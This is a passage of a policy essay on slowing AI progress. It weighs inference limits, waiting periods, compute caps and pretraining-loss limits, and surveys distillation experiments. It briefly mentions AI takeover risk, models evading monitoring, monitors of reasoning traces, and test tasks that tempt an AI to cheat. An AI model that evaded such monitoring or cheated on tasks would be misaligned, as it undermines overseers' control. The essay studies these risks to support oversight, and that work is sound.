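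The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. A limit could exempt a few supervised runs in which evaluators give a model far more inference than anyone else may use, to see what later models will do at lower cost. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin said that spending $10,000 an hour now might preview what will cost $10 an hour in three years. Ord suggested that a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI at the United Nations could be worth $6 million. The company would have to keep the outputs of such runs out of its training data.

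### Lowering the limit for each new model

A fixed limit on inference restricts a model less as its weights improve, so a regulator could reset the limit for every new model. Pachocki of OpenAI proposed a similar measure, common limits based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A reset inference limit would instead cap what the model can do with its weights and allowed inference together.

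Suppose the ceiling is 27 on Ord's scale. A model with 25.7 in its weights would reach 27.1 with 100 times its basic inference, so the regulator has to allow it a little less. The allowed multiple is

10^((27 − weights) / 0.7)

which here is about 72. The company runs the model at that limit and trains a successor on the outputs. As before, half of the gain from inference goes into the successor's weights, and the regulator then works out a new multiple.

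| | Weights alone | Allowed inference multiple | Total at the limit | Total with 10,000 times the basic inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 25.7 | 72 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Second model | 26.35 | 8.5 | 27 | 29.15 |
| Third model | 26.675 | 2.9 | 27 | 29.475 |

The total never rises above 27. The company still benefits, because the third model does the same work as the first with about a twenty-fifth of the inference. That could make its products much cheaper and let it run about 25 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. A per-task limit that holds each researcher at 27 therefore might not slow the research as a whole. To do that, a cap on total inference would have to be lowered as well.

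The regulator's calculation depends heavily on the exchange rate between inference and training. At a rate of 0.5, the bottom of the range behind Ord's 0.7, the first model could safely use about 400 times its basic inference, but at 1, the top of the range, it could safely use only 20 times. A cautious regulator would have to set the limit at 20 times, then measure the next model and set a new limit before the company used it. Pretraining loss could provide an early estimate, because Kaplan says it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but reinforcement learning would still change that estimate.

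Re-setting the limit works only while students don't surpass their limited teachers, and a verifier may let students surpass them. Suppose the company runs the first model 100 times on each problem, keeps every run within the limit and trains only on answers that pass a reliable check. If the 100 runs are worth as much as one run 100 times as long, which is optimistic, the checked answers represent a level of 28.4 rather than 27. Half of the gain over the first model's weights is then 1.35, so the successor's weights reach 27.05, which is above the ceiling of 27 after one round and before the successor uses any extra inference.

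Even when the ceiling holds, the capability the model would have without the limit keeps rising. The last column of the table assumes that the model can make good use of 10,000 times its basic inference. If a company or government dropped the limit, capability would jump by 1.5 with the first model and by almost 2.5 with the third, equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 30 and about 300.

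Theft becomes more serious for the same reason. In the Forethought essay, Ord argued that reliance on inference makes weights less worth stealing, because the thief would still have to pay for the inference. Training on the outputs reverses this, since a thief would need 72 times the basic inference to bring the first model up to 27 but only 2.9 times to bring up the third. A thief with plenty of chips could go well beyond 27, although Ord told 80,000 Hours that anyone with that much compute could perhaps have trained their own model.

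In the table, the weights get closer to 27 each round without reaching it. But companies also improve their models through more pretraining and better algorithms. If these add just 0.2 a round, the second model's weights reach 26.55, the third's 26.975 and the fourth's about 27.19. The formula then allows the fourth model roughly half of its basic inference, which is too little for even a short answer. No setting is safe, so the regulator would have to forbid all use of the model, or would have needed to stop the company from training it.

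## The case for controls on training and on how models are used

A third view is that regulators should control the data, code and research that earlier models contribute to the next one. Once a model is unsafe at every inference setting, limits on inference come too late, because training has already put the dangerous capability into the weights. Under controls on these contributions, a company could let a model reason for any length of time, provided that it kept the results out of the successor's development or introduced them slowly.

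Most of the proposals that fit this view aim to slow recursive self-improvement and have little to do with inference limits. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At the mild end, AI companies use models to write code that filters data and to speed up the arithmetic on their chips, as they have for years. At the far end, a future model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks the mild end is unremarkable and the far end dangerous, so a rule has to draw a line between them. There are at least five designs for such a rule.

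| Design | Example of a rule | Who had adopted it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar outputs from training | A company may not train a successor on anything its best model produced | Nobody |
| Hold them for a time | A company may not use a new model for AI research until 60 days after training it | Anthropic, for 14 days, as an experiment |
| Admit only some purposes | A company may use a new model for safety research but not to improve capabilities | Anthropic, during the same 14 days |
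| Count the compute that made them | Inference that produces training data counts towards a cap on research computing | Nobody, as a cap |
| Test the successor before use | Staff may only test a new model until a fixed period has passed | Nobody, as a fixed period |

### What a waiting period covers

The waiting period, which Amodei included among his principles for legislation in November 2026, is the most developed of these ideas. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not "be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially. The proposal is an outline for a law, and no government has enacted it.

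Anthropic's own trial is shorter. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that the delay could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, complains that Amodei won't impose the longer wait on Anthropic without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same.

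Both texts restrict what a company does with the model, but neither mentions its outputs. Making training data for a successor enhances its capabilities, so the legal version would probably forbid it during the wait. Anthropic's promise is less clear because it covers research, and a company under the same promise could argue that running a finished model overnight to write practice problems is routine production. Nothing indicates that Anthropic reads its promise this way, but a law would need to settle the point.

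Neither text covers outputs that a model produces during the wait and the company uses afterwards. The company may still use the model for other purposes, such as safety research, and this work produces code, solved problems and reasoning traces. Suppose a model solves 1,000 hard problems a day for a permitted purpose. When a 60-day wait ends, the company has 60,000 solutions and can train on all of them at once. A stricter rule could bar the company from training on each output until 60 days after the model produced it. That would require records of where each piece of training data came from, which may be hard to keep.

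The wait doesn't apply to older models, and Gould and Bostock point out that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Extra inference could narrow the gap. By Ord's rule, a model that is 60 days behind can catch up by using about 1.5 times as much inference per task if effective compute grows fivefold a year, or about 2.1 times as much if it grows 25-fold. These figures are rough, and longer reasoning doesn't help with every task, but a company with spare computing power could offset much of a short wait by using more inference on its older model. A cap on total inference would make that harder, so the two kinds of control could work better together than separately.

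### How much time a wait would buy

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calculated how little the 14-day trial might achieve. Suppose it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. A 14-day wait for each generation then adds

6 × 14 = 84 days

or less than three months. The sum assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that nothing builds up for use afterwards. Häggström chose these assumptions to favour Anthropic, and he thinks that six generations may be a gross overestimate.

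The same calculation gives 360 days for a 60-day wait and 540 days for a 90-day wait, which would roughly match the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his first essay on pacing. But this assumes that progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock found much shorter delays when they used the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff, in which research continues. They concluded that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two.

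Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones: the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
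| Source | Lifland | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. His estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. His 14-day estimate assumes that the wait continues throughout the takeoff. Both sets of results come from the same group's modelling, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

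Anthropic separately delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland says the modelling suggests this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is a little higher. The delay affects only one run, and Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait is a third as long, but it would apply to every new frontier model and keep each one out of capabilities research. If the modelling is right, restricting which models do the research slows progress more than postponing one training run.

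Häggström's objection is also moral. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, so a better-worded waiting period would still be inadequate in his view.

### Barring a model from AI research

A permanent ban on training on a model's outputs would avoid the problem of those outputs becoming usable when a waiting period ends. The closest proposals restrict how a model is used rather than training on its outputs. In a June Twitter post, Howard (2026), an AI researcher and entrepreneur, called for the company with the top-ranked model to agree not to use it for frontier AI work. Everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that no single company would gain a dangerous amount of power.

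The second claim is more convincing than the first. Suppose company A has the best model, and companies B and C use it to write code and training data. If B then builds something better, the frontier has advanced, and the rule applies to B instead of A. Company A could also keep using its second-best model. The rule might slow the leader, but it would give the leader's competitors the most useful outputs available.

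Howard would rather open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it down. His proposal was a challenge to Anthropic, which he described as the top company at the time. He said that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should prevent its own staff from using that model for frontier research. Anthropic's trial does this for 14 days per model.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a more general restriction, a capability freeze, in which regulators choose a level of capability and companies may not use any model above it for AI research. Under a lag, companies may instead use models that are at least a certain age, or models no more capable than those they had at that time. The permitted level can therefore rise over time, whereas a freeze keeps it fixed until someone changes the rule.

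Either rule can cover only the company's internal work or outside customers as well. An internal rule leaves a large gap if the company has already released the model, because customers could use it for AI research and a competitor could train on its answers while the rule still held back the developer's own researchers. The AI Futures Project has argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, partly because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil. A rule that covers only internal use loses some of that benefit.

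### Allowing safety research but not capabilities research

Anthropic's trial bans research with a new model only when the research aims to improve capabilities. This lets the company study how the model behaves, and perhaps use it to make other models safer, before the model contributes to a successor.

But the same output can serve both safety research and the training of a more capable successor. Suppose a safety team asks a model to write 10,000 programming tasks that tempt an AI to cheat, with a grader that detects the cheating. The tasks can reveal whether a model is trustworthy, and they can also be used as a reinforcement learning environment in which the next model learns to program better. How much the successor learns from them doesn't depend on whether the team's aim was safety.

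A rule could cover the purpose of the later training as well as the original research. The company would then need permission to move the 10,000 tasks from the safety team to the team that trains the successor. This would be stricter than Anthropic's promise, but someone would still have to decide which kinds of training count as improving capabilities. For example, teaching a model to find security holes in its own code would make it both safer and more capable.

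Such a rule could also discourage companies from building safety tools if they had to prove that each one was useless for improving capabilities. Regulators could accept some leakage and concentrate on large transfers, such as a data set that took months of inference to produce.

### Counting the compute behind the outputs

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the computing that companies use for capabilities research, whether for training or inference. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then shift computing towards safety research and serving customers.

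One example covers the problem of customer outputs that later become training data. An unrestricted company spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers, and another 2% on customer inference whose outputs it trains on, so the total for capabilities is 66%. After the shift, research takes 19% and the capabilities total is 20%, so about 1% goes to customer inference whose outputs are used for training.

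Under the same accounting, the million units the company spent on long answers in the earlier amortization example would count towards the limit on capabilities work.

When a company serves a customer, though, it may not know whether it will ever train on the conversation. It could report a year of inference as customer service and train on the logs the following year. The regulator would need either to correct the earlier year's figures or to count the computing in the year of training. Otherwise, companies would have an incentive to store outputs and train on them later.

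Auditors would need detailed records. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen show a sample log that lists each job's chips, hours, model and data, and who ran it. They argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even then by taking additional measures. If that means six percentage points, a company with a 20% allocation could be using almost a third more than it should. If it means 6% of the allocation, the error would be only 1.2 points.

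Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. This is considerably longer than the delays estimated for a 60-day wait, but they still expect it to be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up more durable controls. elifland and romeo think compute caps are about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them, since the cap would slow research immediately and the lag would have longer-term benefits.

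A compute cap limits how much computing a company uses, regardless of how useful the results are. A company with less computing for research would reserve it for the most valuable work, and developing a good grader or training algorithm might take very little computing. The cap would therefore probably be more effective at limiting large volumes of synthetic data than at preventing a few important ideas.

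### What existing laws count

Current laws count some of this computing, but they use the total to decide which models or companies have extra duties. They don't stop a company from training on AI outputs or make it wait before doing so.

The European Union's AI Act takes the broadest approach. Its recital 111 counts the computing used in activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation as well as pretraining and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do the same. Inference that produces training data can therefore count toward the threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk. A developer can still cross the threshold if it accepts the resulting duties.

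California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, so it is less clear whether a company must count the inference that produced a student model's training examples.

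According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Whether a capable model falls above or below a threshold can therefore depend on what computation the developer has to count.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so the final act may treat distilled models differently.

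### Testing a successor before staff use it

Controls on data and computing can miss a useful idea, but a test of the finished model may reveal the capability the idea produced. Amodei's proposals include risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally, and mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more specific design. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days, the developer's staff could use that version only for safety testing. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems take longer to find as models become more capable. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, for instance to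 counter a model that was already causing damage.

The proposal develops the AI Futures Project's idea of allowing AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. Its own delay is shorter and mainly meant to give people time to test the model, so it would hold back research for much less time than a nine-month lag.

annawang would let a developer continue training the same weights during the test period. Blocking this would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and their unused improvements in training methods would accumulate. But the exemption also covers reinforcement learning, so a company could keep running long reasoning attempts and training on the good ones throughout the wait. Each new version would need its own test period before wider use, but by then it would already have become more capable.

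Tests also have to detect the dangerous capability, and people have to agree on what to do about it. Lifland expects disputes over which models to block, because so little is known about how to measure the risks. He still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. For slowing progress, however, he prefers compute caps to rules that let a company proceed once it has improved its safety measures.

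### Limiting pretraining loss

The common limits that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed in November 2026 would control training partly by measuring the results of pretraining. One such measure is pretraining loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. As an example of a milestone that would let companies cross a limit, Pachocki gives a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning traces (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

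An advantage of measuring loss is that it doesn't matter whether people or AI models made an improvement. If an earlier model's code or synthetic data makes pretraining more effective, the improvement can show up in the new model's loss. A common limit on loss could therefore restrain the successor without anyone tracing every output that helped build it.

Loss is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two companies' models each have a total loss of 1,000 units on the same passage. If the first model divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. A minimum permitted loss of 0.68 per token would stop only the second company, although both models predict the passage equally well. Larsen, Lifland and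 Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared data set for comparing companies. The comparison would also need a common unit, such as loss per character.

Companies could also make a model's loss look worse without making the model much less useful. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its measured loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but might miss subtler ones. To catch those, they might have to inspect the training data and algorithms, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

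Kaplan argued against relying on loss alone. Loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into that stage. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan thinks this could increase the risk that models behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

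That shift would also matter for inference limits, because it would push companies towards training that moves the benefits of long reasoning into the weights. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. Those AI researchers could probably then build even smarter models despite the limit.

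*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another drawback of Kaplan's proposal. While the limit was in place, companies could find better ways to train models, and if it ended, they could apply all of those improvements at once. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and warn that other developers could steal the unused improvements before then. They would prefer a limit that also restricted progress in pretraining algorithms.

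They still support even a simple limit on loss. The extra time might be worth more than the faster progress that follows, and regulators might lift the limit gradually or never lift it. They also hope a first common standard would make it easier to add controls on later stages of training.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. 凤凰网科技 reports that he thinks these measures could work together with a waiting period. If a company responded to a limit on loss by doing more reinforcement learning, tests of the finished model could reveal the gain. But those tests could only happen after training, so the waiting period would have to be long enough to run them and act on the results.

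## How much of the gain from long reasoning can be trained into the weights?

How quickly successors overcome an inference limit depends largely on how much of the benefit of long reasoning can be trained into them. A successor trained on the outputs of long reasoning may get more answers right while reasoning for as long as the earlier model did, or it may get the same answers with less inference. Only the second is amortization in the strict sense. Both raise what a model can do under a fixed limit, but the first helps only if the limit allows long reasoning.

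Researchers use three main training methods, which differ in which model writes the training text and in what makes the teacher better than the student. Most experiments used small open models and tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### Supervised training on selected traces

In the simplest method, a teacher answers many questions using plenty of inference, and a verifier or a majority vote picks out the good answers. Training then makes the student more likely to write the selected text. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

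L = −Σ log S(yₜ | hₜ)

Here yₜ is the token at position t of the selected text, hₜ is the question plus everything before that token, and S is the probability the student gives to the token. The sum runs over all the tokens and is larger when the student gives the text a lower probability. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

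The student learns to write long traces if the selected text includes the teacher's reasoning trace, and to answer directly if the text includes only the final answer. The second case is strict amortization.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained on answers alone, using Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. On two of their tasks, the teacher rephrased each question and then answered it. They sampled eight times for each question, kept the majority answer and dropped questions without a majority, so they needed no answer key.

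One task was to work out whether a coin is heads up after a described series of flips. The untrained model was right 56.1% of the time when it answered directly and 77.2% when it rephrased the question first, which took an average of 112 tokens per question. After training, the model scored 75.7% with 50 tokens. Training kept about 93% of the gain from rephrasing and used less than half as many tokens.

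The other task was to join the last letters of several words. The model scored 30% when answering directly and 44.5% with rephrasing, while the trained student scored 98%. The student did so much better than its teacher that it gained more than the benefit of rephrasing. Filtering by majority vote helped, since training without it reached only 87.5%. But training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised accuracy from 30% to 69.5%, so much of the improvement came from practising one narrow task.

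Complex mathematics was a failure. When a problem needed written working, Yu and colleagues could not train the model to skip it.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released small models trained on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with the reasoning left in. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the versions with 7 billion and 14 billion weights scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. These models learned to reason well at length, so this isn't strict amortization. But they are much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, so a cap on operations would let them write longer reasoning traces than it could.

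The choice of teacher also affects how much the student learns. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The original model solved 41% of the puzzles at the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 91%. Supervised training of the original model on the improved model's outputs reached 88%, recovering about 94% of the gain. Training on correct answers from an outside model reached only 60.5% with LLaMA-70B and 61.7% with GPT-4o.

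He and colleagues attribute this to the outputs being closer to what the student would write itself. That may be right, but the improved model was also much better at Countdown than LLaMA-70B, which needed sixteen attempts per puzzle to solve 81%. Checking the answers also clearly mattered. The student solved 63% after training on only the correct answers among its own revisions, and 52.9% after training on all of them.

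### On-policy distillation

A student trained on a teacher's text sees few of the mistakes that it will make itself. If it goes wrong early in a long answer, it is soon in a situation that its training never covered. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it:

1. The student answers a question.
2. The teacher processes that answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each token.
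3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher rated it higher than the student did, and less likely if the teacher rated it lower.

With T for the teacher's probabilities, the loss is the average, over answers that the student writes, of

Σ [log S(yₜ | hₜ) − log T(yₜ | hₜ)]

This average is called the reverse KL divergence, and it is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the token adds log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes it less likely. If the student gave 0.3 and the teacher 0.6, the token adds about −0.7 and training makes it more likely. A long answer therefore provides thousands of small corrections, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may provide a single score for the whole answer.

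Thinking Machines Lab tested on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. Supervised training on 400,000 examples had brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% using about 77,000 questions. By extrapolation, supervised training would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth as much computing as supervised training would have if the examples already existed, and about a thirtieth as much if the lab also had to generate them.

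The earlier Qwen3 Technical Report describes a similar saving. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 55% to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of chip time, while on-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

The teacher in this method doesn't reason before it scores a token. It passes on only what is already in its weights, so a company that wants to transfer the benefit of long reasoning must first train that benefit into a teacher. Thinking Machines Lab did this in another experiment by improving Qwen3-8B-Base with 70 steps of reinforcement learning. It then used the improved model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched the teacher's performance in fewer than ten steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning.

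Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for good strategies, and that teaching a strategy takes little compute once a model has found it. An inference limit would therefore mainly slow the search, and would do little to stop a company from teaching the strategies it finds to other models, including models it plans to run under a tight cap.

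A teacher that only scores text generates no tokens, so its work would count toward a cap on operations but not toward a cap on generated tokens.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation uses the same model as teacher and student, but gives only the teacher extra information, such as a worked solution or an error message. The student generates an answer, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

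If c is the extra information, the loss is the average, over answers that the student writes, of

Σ KL( S(· | hₜ) ‖ S(· | hₜ, c) )

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over every token v that could come next. The student therefore also learns about tokens that it didn't choose. Training changes only the student's side of the comparison, because otherwise the teacher could drift towards the student and ignore the extra information. Some versions replace this KL divergence with a more symmetrical measure.

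This teacher is better because it has extra information rather than because it reasons for longer. Self-distillation moves a gain from inference into the weights only if inference produced that information, for example if one of many attempts at a problem passed a test and became the worked solution.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave solutions written by a more powerful model to the teacher copy. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the average score of Qwen3-8B rose from 50.0% to 52.2%. Supervised training on the same solutions left it at 50.0%. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each problem, raised it to 51.3%.

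The gains were small but required generating relatively few tokens. On a 4-billion-weight model, self-distillation was four to eight times more efficient than GRPO in tokens generated. It used one attempt per problem, cut off at 2,048 tokens, whereas GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,384. Every model could write up to 38,000 tokens at test time, so the improvement was in long reasoning and didn't show that the model needed less of it. A per-task cap of a few thousand tokens would have allowed the training but prevented much of the reasoning it improved.

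Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, took the extra information from the model's own attempts. In their method, SDPO, the teacher copy sees an error message or a successful attempt. Across science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and SDPO's answers were less than a third as long. The largest difference was in chemistry, where five hours of training raised the open model Olmo3-7B-Instruct from 22.8% to 80.0% with SDPO and to 56.7% with GRPO. SDPO's chemistry answers were as little as an eleventh as long as GRPO's.

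A model that becomes both more accurate and briefer benefits from both changes. By Ord's rule, using a third of the inference for the same result is worth about 0.33, and using an eleventh is worth about 0.73. The earlier example of a fixed limit assumed a gain of 0.7 per round. SDPO reaches this only in its best case, and the comparison is with a model trained by GRPO rather than with the original model.

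SD-Zero is the clearest case of strict amortization because He et al. measured token counts at each stage. In the first of its two phases, a model attempts a problem, is told whether its answer was right, and writes a revision. The researchers generated 40,000 attempts and revisions, kept 6,000 traces that ended in a correct answer, and trained the model on them. They did this separately for mathematics and programming.

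The reported average gains of 7.8% and 9.2% are percentage points. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 49.8% to 57.6%, a relative increase of about 16%, and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rose from 41.1% to 50.3%, a relative increase of about 22%. GRPO used somewhat more generated answers and raised the two models to 53.1% and 44.8%.

After the first phase the model often revised its work in the middle of an answer, which made its answers much longer. The second phase used self-distillation to remove the extra length. A frozen copy of the model, told whether the student's answer was right, scored each token. Average accuracy rose again, to 60.3% and 51.5%. The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2024 show how the tokens changed:

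| Stage | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.6% | 3,708 |
| After training on revisions | 66.7% | 8,458 |
| After self-distillation | 68.3% | 3,518 |

The first-phase model would often have exceeded a cap of 4,000 tokens per answer, but most of the final model's answers would probably fit within it. The final model used about 42% as many tokens as the first-phase model, a reduction equivalent to roughly 0.27 by Ord's rule. That may understate the progress, because the original model might have needed far more than 8,458 tokens to reach 68.3%, if it could reach that score at all.

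### Changing the weights during a task

Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO to one problem at a time. The model attempts a hard programming problem and receives error messages. Training then makes the model more likely to write what a copy of it that had seen those messages would have written, and it tries again. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score can't improve the model before its first success, because every failed attempt gets the same score.

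One test of SDPO, which updates the model's weights, used nine problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Given 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts with fixed weights and 35.6% for attempts that kept earlier error messages in the prompt. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other two approaches to reach a 22% chance of success. It also solved one problem that neither of them did, after 321 attempts.

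These success rates are higher than they would be on a random set of equally hard problems, because the researchers kept only problems that at least one approach had solved. The comparison is still informative because one round of feedback was rarely enough on these problems, so the model had to build up what it learned over many attempts.

A rule that separates inference from training is hard to apply here, because the model is answering a single question, as in inference, while its weights are changing, as normally happens in training. If a per-task limit exempted training, a company could avoid the limit by calling all 2,750 attempts training.

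Rules based on training-compute thresholds wouldn't catch it either. Suppose each attempt is 8,000 tokens long, and writing it, scoring it and updating the model take a total of ten operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights, 2,750 attempts would take about 1.8 × 10^18 operations, less than a five-millionth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

A more precise rule would count all the computing used between the arrival of a task and the answer, whether or not the weights change. If the company then deletes any changed weights, the episode has the same effect as an unusually long run. If it keeps them, they are a new version of the model, and controls on successors should apply.

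Even this definition leaves out computing done before the task arrives. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) studied "sleep-time compute", in which a model works on background material before anyone asks about it. Later answers need less inference, and the saving grows with the number of questions about the same material. The weights don't change, but the company does the compute-intensive reasoning once and uses it many times. A cap on total inference would count this preparation, but a per-task cap would need a rule for dividing it among the later questions.

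### Why training sometimes makes reasoning worse

SDPO's short answers look like an advantage in chemistry, but in mathematics short answers can be a sign of damage. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares how a model with 7 billion weights reasons when it is shown a solution and when it is not. Showing it the solution cut its average response from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and its use of words such as "wait" and "maybe" from about 183 times to about nine.

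They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. Training on the answers written without help lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on those written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. In the second case, the model had learned to write as though it already had the solution, and it no longer reconsidered a bad start. A verifier would have passed all 800 examples because their final answers were right.

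*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers trained models on their own traces with expressions of doubt suppressed. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 saw its AIME 2024 score fall from 50% to 30%, and three other models also got worse. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points and the weakest models' results depend on a handful of answers.

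Kim and colleagues think the range of tasks explains the difference between chemistry and mathematics. If the test problems closely resemble the training problems, a student model can safely learn a short, confident method. Mathematics tests contain more unfamiliar problems, so the model needs to detect its mistakes and try another approach. If this is right, strict amortization works best for routine tasks, where an inference limit also matters least.

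This damage can be avoided. In *STEPS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran SDPO on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, and accuracy on held-out problems fell 18 to 19 points from an early peak. They then limited self-distillation to the first 40 training steps and at most a quarter of the tokens in each answer, and continued with GRPO. This version beat GRPO alone by 2.76 points on average.

Self-distillation is especially hard with models that already write long exploratory traces. He et al. tried an existing form of it, in which the teacher sees worked solutions, on Qwen3-4B. The model's AIME 2024 score fell from 73.5% to 63.7% when the student reasoned at length during training, but hardly changed when they turned long reasoning off during training. The false starts in a long trace may be useful exploration, and a teacher that scores one token at a time can't easily tell them from errors.

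### Hard problems, mismatched teachers and narrow gains

The problems that matter most for an inference limit are those the model can't yet solve within it. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-policy distillation could teach a student model to solve such problems. They trained Qwen-3 and Phi-4 models only on competition problems that the student failed, using five versions of the method in eight configurations, and accuracy fell in all eight. If training were as likely to help as to harm, all eight results would move in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The same process raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the student hadn't failed most of the training problems.

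Their explanation is that the teacher continues from whatever the student has written, so its scores are useful after a correct start but can reinforce the error after a wrong one. SDPO did make progress on problems the model almost never solved, but its teacher copy had error messages from running the code. For hard problems, a company may therefore need feedback from outside the model as well as a good teacher.

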